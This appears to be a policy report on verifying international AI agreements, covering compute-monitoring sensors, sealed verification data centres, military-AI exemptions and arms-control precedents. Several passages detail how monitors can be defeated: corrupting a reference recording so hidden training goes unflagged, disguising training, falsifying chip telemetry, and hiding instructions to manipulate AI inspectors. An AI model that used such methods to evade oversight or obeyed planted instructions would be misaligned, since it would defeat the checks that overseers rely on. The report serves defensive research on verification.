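A site with 100,000 H100s performs about 1.26 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year at the effective speed used earlier. A secret training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take up 8 per cent of that. If A hid the run with false records, fewer than 40 checks would give B a 95 per cent chance of finding one. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, B would need about 3,800 checks. These figures assume that every check of a false record exposes it, but researchers have found ways to fake some training records, and the tests for detecting such fakes are still incomplete.

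Honest work can also fail to match, because chips round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different answer. If B ignores small differences, A can hide information in them. Cankaya argues that an exact match is possible without slowing A's work if A records the type of chip, the software, how it divided the work between chips, and how many requests it processed together. So far Cankaya has demonstrated this on a model with four billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models.

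### How the methods fit together

| Method | What it can establish | What it exposes | Existing chips? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inspectors and cameras** | The declared chips are there and nobody has tampered with the equipment | Layout and equipment | Yes | Ready |
| **Features inside chips** | Which code, data and model the chips used | Very little, unless someone breaks the security | Some newer ones | On sale, but probably not secure against a state |
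| **Network taps** | A's stored records match the traffic | Hashes only | Yes, at the edge of the site | Ordinary taps are common; a version that rivals could both trust is at the design stage |
| **Power and current sensors** | The chips behave as they should under the declared work | Power patterns, which may reveal details of a model | Yes | Tests on small numbers of chips, and simulations |
| **Re-running samples** | The reported work produces the reported result | Only a verdict, if the trusted chips are secure | Yes | Research prototypes |

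Re-running reported work can confirm that it is real, but can't reveal work that A left out of its records. Sensors can detect that the chips did extra work but can't identify it, so Baker and colleagues combine the two methods. If A leaves a training run out of its records, the sensors should show more activity than the records account for. If A fills the gap with invented work, the re-run should fail. The trusted chips can then test the declared models against the rules.

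Another combination uses taps instead of sensors to look for missing work, and a third relies on features inside the chips. These are the three technical layers among the six that Baker and colleagues proposed, and B could use all three in case one fails. They are not fully independent, because the combinations with taps and sensors both need trusted chips to analyse the evidence, so one flaw in those chips could weaken both. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would add a different kind of evidence, because A would need people to tamper with any of this equipment.

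### An experiment on one chip

Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) is the most detailed test of a current sensor. Kimpson recorded the chip's current during permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. Earlier researchers had mostly trained a program on examples of permitted and forbidden work, which could miss forbidden work disguised in a way the examples didn't cover.

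Kimpson clamped a sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The permitted work was sitting idle or running a small language model, and the forbidden work was training, either openly or disguised in one of five ways. Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows and reduced each one to 25 numbers describing the shape of the signal. A program trained only on windows of permitted work then scored how unusual each window was.

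To set the threshold, Kimpson scored a separate set of permitted recordings and chose the level that only 5 per cent of them exceeded. The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained forbidden training, including the disguised training.

Kimpson then ran the program as a continuous monitor on recordings from another day, in which episodes of training lasting from five seconds to four minutes alternated with the declared work. The monitor raised an alarm when three of five successive windows exceeded the threshold. It caught all 188 episodes that Kimpson scored, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

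An alarm means only that the chip is doing something A didn't declare. While the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time. It also flagged training runs that discarded every change to the model and so trained nothing. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry but isn't a finding of guilt.

### When the reference recording is wrong

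The monitor depends on recordings of permitted work, which Kimpson calls the reference. One part of the reference is used to train the program on what is normal, and a separate part is used to set the threshold. If inspectors forget to include a type of permitted work in either part, the mistake is obvious. When Kimpson left out idle time, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle.

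If the idle recordings are missing only from the part of the reference that teaches the program, the mistake is much harder to notice. The program gives idle time high scores because it was taught without any, and those scores raise the threshold because the other part of the reference still includes idle time. In Kimpson's test, the threshold rose from 0.629 to 0.786, above the scores of the hidden training. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms, so B would see exactly what a working monitor would show at an honest data centre.

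A could cause the same failure on purpose by training a model while B's inspectors record the reference. The threshold is the level that 5 per cent of the recordings exceed, so training needs to make up only about 5 per cent of them to raise the threshold above the level of some kinds of hidden training.

B can test the monitor by asking A to run some training openly. This test would expose the monitor that missed every episode, because that monitor flagged only 0.17 per cent of ordinary training. But when Kimpson added a small amount of training to the recordings used to set the threshold, the monitor still flagged more than 99 per cent of ordinary training and completely missed a disguised run. B's test therefore has to resemble the training that A might hide, and B may not be able to predict what that training would look like.

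B also has to spread its recordings over several days. In a smaller check, a reference from a single session flagged 29 per cent of the same permitted work on other days. During every session, B needs some independent assurance of what the chip is doing. Similarly, nuclear inspectors have to establish that a reference warhead is genuine before they compare another warhead with it.

Even if the reference is sound, the evidence comes from one chip running one small model of 168 million parameters. The largest models have thousands of times as many parameters and train on thousands of chips together. A commercial data centre also runs many models under changing demand, and its reference would have to cover all of them. Kimpson did not test how large the reference would become, or how the monitor would perform against an opponent who adjusted a disguise to defeat it.

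### Other experiments in 2026

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) also measured the current to one H200, but with 17 public language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their program, trained on labelled examples, distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were not in those examples. Training was easiest to recognise at the end of each step, when the chip updates the model's weights. The update mostly involves moving data in and out of memory, so the current briefly drops.

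The chip's own readings can serve a similar purpose without a new sensor. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Their program was 98.2 per cent accurate across nine types of GPU, with up to eight chips working together. This method would suit a cloud company that wants to monitor its customers' computing. It is less suitable between states, because A's own software collects the readings and could send false ones. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their results depend on hardware that prevents this.

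Measuring the power use of a whole building would require far fewer sensors. During a large training run, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and the power rises and falls with each cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method from sonar that can follow this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. From five minutes of readings, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

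All the power readings in that study came from a simulation in which the main job used 90 per cent of the computing power, so the results don't show that a meter could find a small training run in a busy building. Other machinery with a similar rhythm would cause false alarms.

| Study | What it measured | Where | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kimpson** | Current to one chip | One H200, one small model | Flagged at least 99.9% of training windows | Needs an honest reference |
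| **Gargiulo and Kulp** | Current to one chip | One H200, 17 models | 97% accurate | May not carry over to other chips and tasks |
| **Rahman and Tajdari** | The chip's own readings | Nine types of GPU | 98.2% accurate | A's software could falsify the readings |
| **Kimpson and colleagues** | Power of a whole building | Simulation | Detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs | No measurements from a real building |

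These percentages measure different things, so the method with the highest one isn't necessarily the best. Kimpson also found that a program can do well on its own test data and badly on other data. One program built to Gargiulo and Kulp's recipe flagged all of Kimpson's recordings of a model processing prompts, which is permitted work, as training. Another version rarely made that mistake but missed every case of one type of hidden training.

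Disguise lowered some of the detection rates, in a few cases by a lot. Detection programs usually did better if they had been trained on other disguises or monitored for longer. In the building simulation, a full day of readings still exposed at least 87 per cent of the best-disguised runs. Disguise also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. In small training runs by Kimpson and colleagues, the disguise that worked best against the building meter required 93 to 267 per cent more computation to reach the same result. With that much extra computation, a hidden run that would have taken a month would take roughly two to four months, which gives B more time to find it.

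### False alarms across 100,000 chips

A false alarm every 8.8 hours sounds rare. But if A's site had a monitor on each of its 100,000 chips, and each had the same false alarm rate, B would receive

100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,400 alarms an hour

or about 270,000 a day, even if A was fully compliant. The real number could be very different. Kimpson's one false alarm came during 8.35 hours of idle time, and the monitor watched the chip running a model for less than half an hour. There were no false alarms in that half-hour, but such a short test can't rule out a rate as high as 6.3 an hour. At that rate, 100,000 busy chips would produce 630,000 alarms an hour. Rahman and Tajdari's program has the same difficulty. Its false positive rate was 3.06 per cent, so a single round of readings from 100,000 compliant chips would wrongly flag about 3,000.

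B can reduce the problem by counting how many chips are in alarm at once. If each false alarm lasted ten seconds, 11,400 an hour would mean about 32 chips giving false alarms at any moment. If the alarms were independent, that number would almost never reach 60. B could therefore respond only when at least 100 chips were in alarm together. To stay below that level, A would have to limit its hidden training to about 70 chips, which would take more than a year to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

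However, false alarms on different chips may not be independent, because a software update or a hot day could affect thousands of chips at once. In Kimpson's recordings, 9 per cent of idle windows exceeded the threshold on one day, compared with 0.1 per cent the day before. If the same shift affected 100,000 idle chips, about 9,000 would exceed the threshold at once. B could check the alarms against the building's temperature and update records, but it would have to allow for such shifts before choosing its limit.

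A building meter measures the combined signal from all the chips. With a 1 per cent false alarm rate for every five minutes, it would raise about three false alarms a day instead of 270,000. Kimpson and colleagues based each decision on a full day of readings and set the rate at 0.1 per cent, or about one false alarm per building every three years. But a small hidden job has little effect on the total.

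B can also check each alarm with a different method before involving a person, such as automatically re-running what A says the chip was doing at the time. Re-running ten seconds of work for each of 11,400 alarms an hour would take about 32 hours of chip time, so 32 trusted chips could keep up if they were as fast as A's. If re-running took 100 times as long, B would need about 3,200 chips. If one in a thousand re-runs of honest work failed because of a technical fault, inspectors would still have about 11 unexplained alarms an hour. B would probably have to pool the signals first and re-run only the work behind the alarms that remained.

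The agreement should also say what happens when these checks do not rule out a violation. Baker and colleagues list possible responses in order of severity. B could ask for an explanation, begin a focused investigation, demand more intrusive checks, ask A to pause the chips, or impose a limited penalty. Without agreed steps, A could dismiss a real violation as a malfunction, or B could treat a malfunction as a violation.

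### A data centre that both sides trust

To investigate an alarm, B needs to know what the chip was computing, which is what A most wants to keep secret. The proposed solution is a small, sealed group of computers that receives the secret data and releases only a verdict. In Cankaya's version, it would stand inside A's data centre, with no connection to the internet, and would work like this:

1. B chooses some of the hashes it has received, either at random or from the time of an alarm.
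2. A loads the matching data into the sealed computers, with the model and the details needed to repeat the work.
3. The computers recalculate the hashes to make sure that A hasn't substituted other data.
4. They repeat the work and compare the result with A's records.
5. They check the work against the agreement, for example by confirming that it was inference with a permitted model.
6. They release a short verdict to both sides. If there is a problem, the verdict identifies the suspicious hashes but doesn't reveal the data.

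Missing data, or data that doesn't match the hash, counts as a failed check. If the data matches but the repeated work gives a different result, A may have lied or the equipment may have malfunctioned, so B investigates further.

A must be sure that the computers won't leak its secrets, and B must be sure that they won't produce a false verdict. Cankaya doubts that the two states could agree on a chip they both trust, because a manufacturer can hide a flaw that is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. The design instead uses at least three sets of computers from different suppliers, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party. Each set does the same work on the same data. A verdict leaves the room only if every set produces the same verdict, and A can read it as it leaves.

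Repeating AI work quickly requires complex chips that neither side fully trusts. Each party would therefore use a simple, carefully checked computer to give the work to a fast chip without telling it the answer A reported. A compromised chip then couldn't just return that answer.

Some information could still leak. B's computers could be programmed to give a wrong answer, which would block the verdict and so send B one bit. The agreement would need to limit how many such faults are allowed. Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter, because the computers hold model weights and customers' data.

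Baker and colleagues describe a simpler division of responsibilities. B would supply, secure and operate the computers, so it could trust the results. A would control the room, supervise B's operators and restrict everything that left. Scher and Thiergart estimated in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a jointly trusted data centre for re-running training could be ready in one to six years. They think strict physical security, with on-site staff who have little outside contact, could replace some of the missing chip security if governments wanted a quicker solution.

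Nuclear scientists have built small systems on the same principle. A sealed device measures the radiation from a warhead, compares it with what a real warhead should emit, and shows inspectors only whether the two match. But these devices run simple software for one fixed task. An AI checking centre would have to run large models and adapt to new rules, which would give an attacker many more places to look for a flaw.

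How clear the verdict is also depends on the rule. Whether a model is on a permitted list has a definite answer, but deciding whether a conversation helped someone design a weapon takes judgement, and no human inspector would be allowed to read the conversation. Cankaya suggests using AI inspectors inside the sealed computers, but A could try to manipulate them with instructions hidden in the text.

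A mathematical method called a zero-knowledge proof might one day make the sealed computers unnecessary. It would let A prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data or the model. The method is still very slow. Cankaya cites a system that took more than 13 minutes on an A100 to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. That may be fast enough to check a small sample of a data centre's work, but not most of it.

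States could begin with a narrower task than checking the whole training run. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that if there are only a few secure devices, states could use them to run agreed tests on a finished model. B would learn whether that model passed, but not how A trained it or whether A had a stronger one.

### The first pilots

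Two companies were building test systems in the summer of 2026. One was Amodo, a British hardware company. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200s. The pilot checks whether a model produced a given output, allowing for small rounding differences. Amodo was also working on power analysis and on ways to confirm that a machine's memory is empty, which would help show that the machine isn't holding an undeclared model.

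Gargiulo and Kulp, and later Kimpson, published results from recordings they made on an H200 that Amodo hosts for outside researchers. Their experiments tested the sensor without the taps or the re-running, so they don't show how well the complete system would work.

The other company, Lucid Computing, is preparing a test in which outsiders attack its system. According to its paper *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the first version uses two servers with eight H100s each to check three claims, including where the computing takes place. An independent team at the institute that hosts the servers plans the attacks, and Lucid doesn't see the plan in advance. The two sides agreed before testing to publish the results even if the attacks succeed. That would make the pilot more informative than a test in which the inventors choose the attacks themselves. But 16 chips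 are too few to measure how often a site with 100,000 chips would raise a false alarm, or how often thousands of its chips would raise one at the same time.

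## Military AI and other systems closed to inspectors

The checks at declared data centres require State A's consent, and its armed forces and intelligence services are the least likely to give it. Governments have also mostly exempted both from the AI rules written so far.

### What existing rules leave out

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest AI law in force. Its *Article 2*, reprinted by Mishcon de Reya, exempts any system that an organisation sells or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Negotiators settled this wording in the final stage of their talks, according to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*. *Recital 24* justifies the exemption on the grounds that national security "remains the sole responsibility of Member States", that international law is a better framework for regulating lethal force, and that national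 security work has its own operational needs.

The exemption depends on a system's use, so if a company sells the same model to a hospital and an army, the Act covers the hospital's copy but not the army's. An army can also buy a civilian product and adapt it for war without bringing that use under the Act.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted a convention on AI in 2024. The *Explanatory Report* (Council of Europe, 2024) says that "a Party is not required to apply" the convention's rules to activities that protect its national security interests. The convention excludes national defence altogether. The drafters took the sentence for that exemption from the organisation's founding statute, which puts defence outside the organisation's remit. National security and defence activities both remain subject to other international law.

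In August 2025 the UN set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue between governments on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) states that both are "limited to the non-military domain" and gives no reason. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* recorded that negotiators had made this limit explicit in a draft two months earlier. A separate resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, covers military AI and excludes civilian AI. The UN therefore discusses military and civilian AI separately, although both can run on the same chips and models.

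Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than ten years in a UN process under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft by the convention's expert group, describes them as weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. According to a United Nations transcript, the group had agreed by September 2026 on the elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding.

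The convention's review conference in Geneva was supposed to settle that question in November. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed negotiating a binding treaty, and about 100 states supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so the majority could not outvote them. Early on 21 November the conference gave the experts another two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the Red Cross regretted the outcome and pointed to a UN resolution from the previous month in which 163 states called for negotiations.

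Verification was not the stated reason for any of these omissions. The EU mainly cited sovereignty, and the Council of Europe cited the limits of its remit. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reported that advocacy groups in Geneva mainly blamed Russia, which, like the United States, wants more freedom to develop such weapons. The reasons governments gave may not be the real ones. But EU countries' own authorities would have enforced the AI Act, and neither it nor the Council of Europe convention would have sent a rival's inspectors to a military base, so the transparency-security trade-off can't explain much here.

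None of these rules requires states to report their military AI, so a later agreement that covered it would have no baseline for verification.

### Military data centres

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, rated how well states could verify various kinds of AI agreement today and after five years of serious work. For rules on what data centres compute, the rating went from "no" to "yes". For rules on AI-enabled weapons, it went only from "very limited" to "limited". These are rough expert judgements that can't be tested until somebody does the work.

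The "yes" is meant to include secret data centres. Harack and colleagues assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for sensitive purposes and that a treaty might have to cover those uses. They propose using sealed computers, like those described earlier, that release only a verdict. In principle, B could learn that A's military had followed the rules without learning anything else, not even where the chips were.

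A treaty that lets armies hide the locations of their declared sites makes undeclared ones harder to find. If B's satellites found an unfamiliar data centre on an army base, it might be the military site whose compliance the sealed computers had already confirmed, or it might be an undeclared one. B couldn't tell which without learning the location that A wanted to protect.

A military might also demand a delay before anyone checks its work, so that the results are no longer useful to an enemy. Harack and colleagues suggest that the delay could change over the life of an agreement. But with a one-year delay, a site with 100,000 H100s could break a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP about twelve times before B checked the first run.

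### Why weapons are harder to check than data centres

A weapon's software can change after an inspection. Suppose country A has 10,000 drones, and country B tests 300 of them at random and finds approved software on all 300. If 1 per cent of the fleet had been running something else, B would have had about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one such drone. The test is good evidence of what the fleet was running that day, but A could update every drone that night. At a data centre, network taps and power sensors keep working after the inspectors leave, but an army is unlikely to accept a device on its drones that reports to a rival during a war.

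The same hardware can also run with or without human approval. The US Navy's Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, has had an automatic mode since about 1980, and the gun looks the same whether that mode is on or off. Changing a drone to operate without human approval may take only a few lines of code.

Unlike data centres, weapons move between factories, stores, bases and battlefields, so B can't put a fence and cameras around a drone. Many drones are also destroyed the first time they are used, so an inspector who wanted to re-examine one might have only the wreckage.

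Finally, inspection reveals how a weapon works in combat, and Harack and colleagues point out that an enemy could use almost any detail of its design to develop countermeasures. For example, if B learned which features A's drones use to recognise a tank, B could change the appearance of its tanks. Sealed computers can test a model without showing it to B, but inspectors can't examine a weapon's wiring without seeing the weapon.

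In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain that nuclear inspectors could use physical measurements to tell weapons apart, and they see no equivalent for AI. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different arrangements of warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, and experts from both sides could check the measurement against an objective standard. AI researchers are learning to interpret models' internal workings, but their methods can't yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

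### Four partial methods

Harack and colleagues divide the life of an AI-enabled weapon into three steps: developing the model, installing it in the weapon, and using the weapon. The first step normally happens in a data centre, where B could check it with the methods already described. The other two steps are harder to check, and they consider four ways to address this difficulty.

| What A would prove | How | Main weakness |
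|---|---|---|
| **The AI can't control certain functions, such as firing** | A neutral inspector examines the design and the weapon itself | An automated system elsewhere could send the command to fire |
| **The weapon is incapable of full autonomy** | A shows that its chips, memory or power supply are too weak | A could replace the parts, and better software may need less computing |
| **The weapon contains an approved model** | The hardware produces a fingerprint of the model | Nobody has built the hardware, and every update needs a new check |
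| **The military used the weapon within the rules** | Chips enforce the rules, or keep records for later review | Armies may not accept weapons that switch themselves off, and records can mislead |

The first two methods are technically possible today. A could try to get around the first by sending commands from a remote computer, but the weapon would have to stay in contact with that computer, which would limit its range and expose it to jamming. But both methods require A to reveal a lot about the design. Harack and colleagues think inspection methods that protect these secrets are possible in theory, perhaps building on devices proposed for checking nuclear warheads.

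In the least speculative version of the third method, A and B would first confirm in a sealed facility that the model followed the rules. They would then load it onto the weapon in a building that both had checked. The weapon would encrypt the model with a key that never left its hardware, and both sides would record its hash as a fingerprint. B could later check the fingerprint on a sample of weapons, or even on wreckage, without being able to read the model. Harack and colleagues hope that several years of work might produce such a system, but say its feasibility is very uncertain.

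Frequent updates would make the facility expensive to run. If A updated 10,000 drones every week and each took ten minutes to load and check, the facility would need ten stations working day and night. A would also have to bring every drone back to it, which is hardly practical in a war. A stricter variant would permanently lock each weapon to one model, but then an army would be unable to respond when the enemy found a way to fool its drones.

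The fourth method would use a chip that stops working if the weapon breaks a simple rule. Similarly, civilian satellite navigation receivers already shut down above a certain speed or height so that nobody can use them to guide missiles. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that such secure chips could restrict a weapon's future behaviour, or prove that a drone is not a military one. An army would worry that a fault, or an enemy who had learned to trigger the rule, could disable its weapons in battle.

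Keeping records is less intrusive. The weapon would save its sensor data and commands. As with a network tap, B would receive only hashes at first, and A would produce the matching data years later, perhaps after the war. At 32 bytes a second, the hashes come to less than 3 megabytes a day, while video at 5 megabits a second comes to 54 gigabytes. A would have to store the full data for years, and Harack and colleagues warn that weapons on long missions might not have room for it. A could keep the data at a base instead, but B would then have to trust that it came from the weapon.

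Even genuine records might not answer B's question. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) points out that a tamper-resistant log can prove that nobody changed an entry but still not establish what the entry means in law. An entry might record that an operator approved a strike at 14:03, but it wouldn't show whether the operator had looked at the target or whether a program had pressed the button. B would need to know much more about A's procedures, and explaining them would reveal how A's forces work.

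### What Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026

The understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI is public mainly because US treasury secretary Scott Bessent described it on television on 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting. As reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, his words contain three different rules: humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

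An automatic gun that shoots down an incoming missile would break the first rule but probably not the other two. If a general approved an attack in which 500 drones then chose their own targets, the attack would satisfy the third rule and break the first. Whether it satisfied the second would depend on what counts as "major". B can't verify compliance until the two sides agree on which rule they meant.

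No written statement from the talks included the understanding, according to VOA. The three-way declaration with Vladimir Putin repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" (News, *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi wanted AI to stay "under human control", but the passage quoted by Rediff (2026) does not mention military decisions. Neither government has announced any way to verify the understanding.

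Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that he supported the aim but warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless their governments defined which decisions people must make. He said the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. If so, China has a reason to interpret the understanding narrowly.

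### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Xi had reached a narrower understanding with Joe Biden in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily deny having agreed to it. The understanding covers one decision, which very few people can make, so it leaves much less room for argument than the phrase "any military decisions".

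The 2024 statement has no verification either, but it probably needs less. Leaders have strong reasons to keep control of nuclear weapons whatever a rival does. A faulty program that launched a missile could destroy the country that built it, and a program that could launch without orders would take power away from the leader. Countries have a much stronger incentive to cheat on limits for conventional weapons, because a drone that operates without human approval can react faster and keep working when the enemy jams its radio.

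The Soviet system Perimeter gives some idea of how hard a violation would be to detect. It entered service in 1985 and was built to order a nuclear strike if an attack had killed the Soviet leadership. Its designers had considered making it fully automatic but, by most accounts, left the final decision to a small crew of officers in a bunker. The system became widely known in the West only in the early 1990s, after the Soviet collapse, and outsiders learned about the crew from people who had worked on it. Satellites could photograph the missiles that carried its signals, but couldn't show whether a person or a machine would give the order.

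### The strike on the school in Minab

A strike in the war between the United States and Iran shows how hard it is to establish an AI system's role, even afterwards. On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people. A Pentagon inquiry counted 123 children among the dead.

US Central Command was using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and helps staff choose targets. Maven used Anthropic's model Claude, among other AI tools. Asked about the strike in June, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said he did not know what role Claude had played (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). Manson and Chang, in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*, quote him as saying "we don't know exactly how these models were used". Amodei still believed that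 the military had followed Anthropic's principle that a human makes the final decision.

The Pentagon has much better evidence. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting on the inquiry, officials blamed old intelligence, a rushed schedule and staff who expected Maven to detect outdated information. The school had once been part of a military compound. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that an American analyst recorded in 2019 that the site had changed, but in a system not connected to the main target database. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing indicated its software was at fault. Zee News found no evidence that Maven had malfunctioned or chosen the school by itself.

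These accounts discuss Maven as a whole and don't establish what Claude contributed. Investigators would need Claude's outputs about the site and a record of who read them. They would also have to judge whether those people would have approved the strike without Claude, which they couldn't determine from any log. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress asked the Pentagon in March about AI's part in selecting the school and received no public answer, according to Vedomosti's *Bloomberg: в США выявили цепочку ошибок* (2026). The Pentagon had still not published its findings in late November.

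A foreign verifier would have known less than any of them. A verifier can identify a Tomahawk from its wreckage, but not the software that its owner used to choose the target.

The case also exposes a weakness in the rule. If people approved the strike, as Amodei believes, it complied with every version of the understanding that Bessent later described. But *Signals in the Noise* (2026) argues that a person can be present without being in control. People can lose control in practice if they have to decide too quickly, can't see the underlying data, or have superiors who reward speed over checking.

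American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, an average of one every 86 seconds. People could have spent longer than that reviewing each target. If 50 officers had shared the work equally over those 24 hours, each would have had 72 minutes per target, and planners could have reviewed some targets long before. A verifier would need to know how many people checked each target, for how long and with what information, but no army gives a rival such details of its planning.

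### Are unverifiable rules worth having?

The argument against a promise to keep human approval is that such approval leaves no physical trace an outsider can measure, and a state that secretly gives it up may gain an advantage in battle. In the example used earlier, restraint was worth 10 to each state and cheating was worth 40 − 50p on average, where p is the chance of detection. If p is 0.05, cheating is worth 37.5. Each state would expect the other to cheat, and one that kept its promise would only put itself at a disadvantage. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, shows that such a ban can fail badly.

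Supporters of rules without inspections can answer that the temptation to cheat is not always large. In 1995 the parties to the convention under which the Geneva talks are held banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. The ban has no inspectors, yet armies have not adopted these weapons on any large scale. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines has no routine inspections either, and its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared a Russian attack. They announced the decision instead of laying mines in secret, so other countries had some warning.

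These cases suggest that a norm can hold without verification while armies have little use for the weapon, or while they feel safe. Neither condition looks likely for AI. Armies want autonomous drones partly because jamming works so well against remote-controlled ones. On this evidence, a ban on AI control of nuclear launches is much more likely to last than a ban on autonomous drones.

Fujimoto and Benz doubt that states are ready for arms control on military AI, since many are still working out how they want to use it. In the meantime, they recommend confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting limits. For example, states could tell each other more about their research on military AI. Governments in the Geneva talks have also favoured softer arrangements. Harack and colleagues describe a trend towards each state publishing its own procedures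 and checking its own weapons, with almost no outside view of the details. B would learn what A's officers are supposed to do and could ask questions if they appeared to do something else, but it would have no way to check whether they followed the procedures.

Fighting may also produce evidence that peacetime inspections can't. If B jams every radio link to A's drones and they keep finding new targets, they are probably choosing the targets themselves, unless a person selected the targets before launch or controls the drones through a fibre-optic cable. B could also examine captured drones, and A's soldiers might disclose how targets were chosen. Such evidence could expose an army that routinely lets machines choose targets, though only after the harm had occurred.

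## Writing an agreement when some systems cannot be checked

If State A's armed forces refuse to open their data centres and State B still wants a deal, the drafters have seven main ways to handle the closed sites. States have tried all seven in agreements on other weapons.

| Option | What speaks for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Omit the closed sites** | A and B can sign the rest | A can move forbidden work there, and a later deal may take decades |
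| **Limit a visible input**, such as electricity | B can check it from outside | A gets more computing from the same input each year |
| **Presume the worst** with a counting rule | B doesn't need to look inside | A pays for work it may not be doing, so it has more reason to hide the whole site |
| **Ban testing or deployment** | Both are often easier to see than possession | A can keep the system ready in storage |
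| **Exchange unverified declarations** | B gets a statement that later evidence may contradict | A can lie, and an honest list gives B targets |
| **Make parallel pledges** | Leaders can act within weeks | Either side can drop its pledge as quickly |
| **Delay the wider deal** until checking improves | Nobody relies on an unchecked promise | Both sides keep building in the meantime |

A single agreement can combine several of these. SALT II, the 1979 treaty that the US Senate never approved, limited a visible input by restricting the size of missile silos. *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, published by The American Presidency Project, barred both sides from enlarging a silo's internal volume by more than 32 per cent. The Soviet Union also promised not to build the third stage of the SS-16, a long-range missile that shared its first two stages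 with the permitted SS-20. Without that promise, it could have stockpiled SS-20s and later added the third stage to turn them into SS-16s.

The treaty's protocol banned the deployment of long-range cruise missiles on land and at sea until the end of 1981 but allowed most tests. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had objected to such an arrangement in talks with President Jimmy Carter in September 1977. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he argued that a cruise missile tested only from aircraft could be mass-produced and then put into launchers on land or ships. Carter acknowledged that the United States had already launched the same missile from aircraft, land and ships. An AI agreement would have a similar gap if it banned the use of a model in weapons but let armies train and store it.

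SALT II also depended on parallel pledges, because it never entered into force. Carter promised in 1980 to observe it as long as the Soviet Union did, and Leonid Brezhnev made a similar promise. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, Ronald Reagan kept the American pledge even after accusing the Soviet Union of violations in 1984 and 1985, then ended it in May 1986. The arrangement lasted about six years, longer than many AI models stay in use, but either side could have left without notice.

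### The SALT II counting rule

SALT II limited launchers for missiles with several independently targeted warheads (MIRVs). Satellites couldn't count the warheads inside a silo, so the drafters counted missiles by type. Once a state had flight-tested a type of missile with two or more such warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them, even if it carried only one. Once a type of launcher had launched such a missile in a test, all launchers of that type counted too, except those used only for testing and training. The United States could watch Soviet flight tests from a distance, so it could apply the rule without opening a silo.

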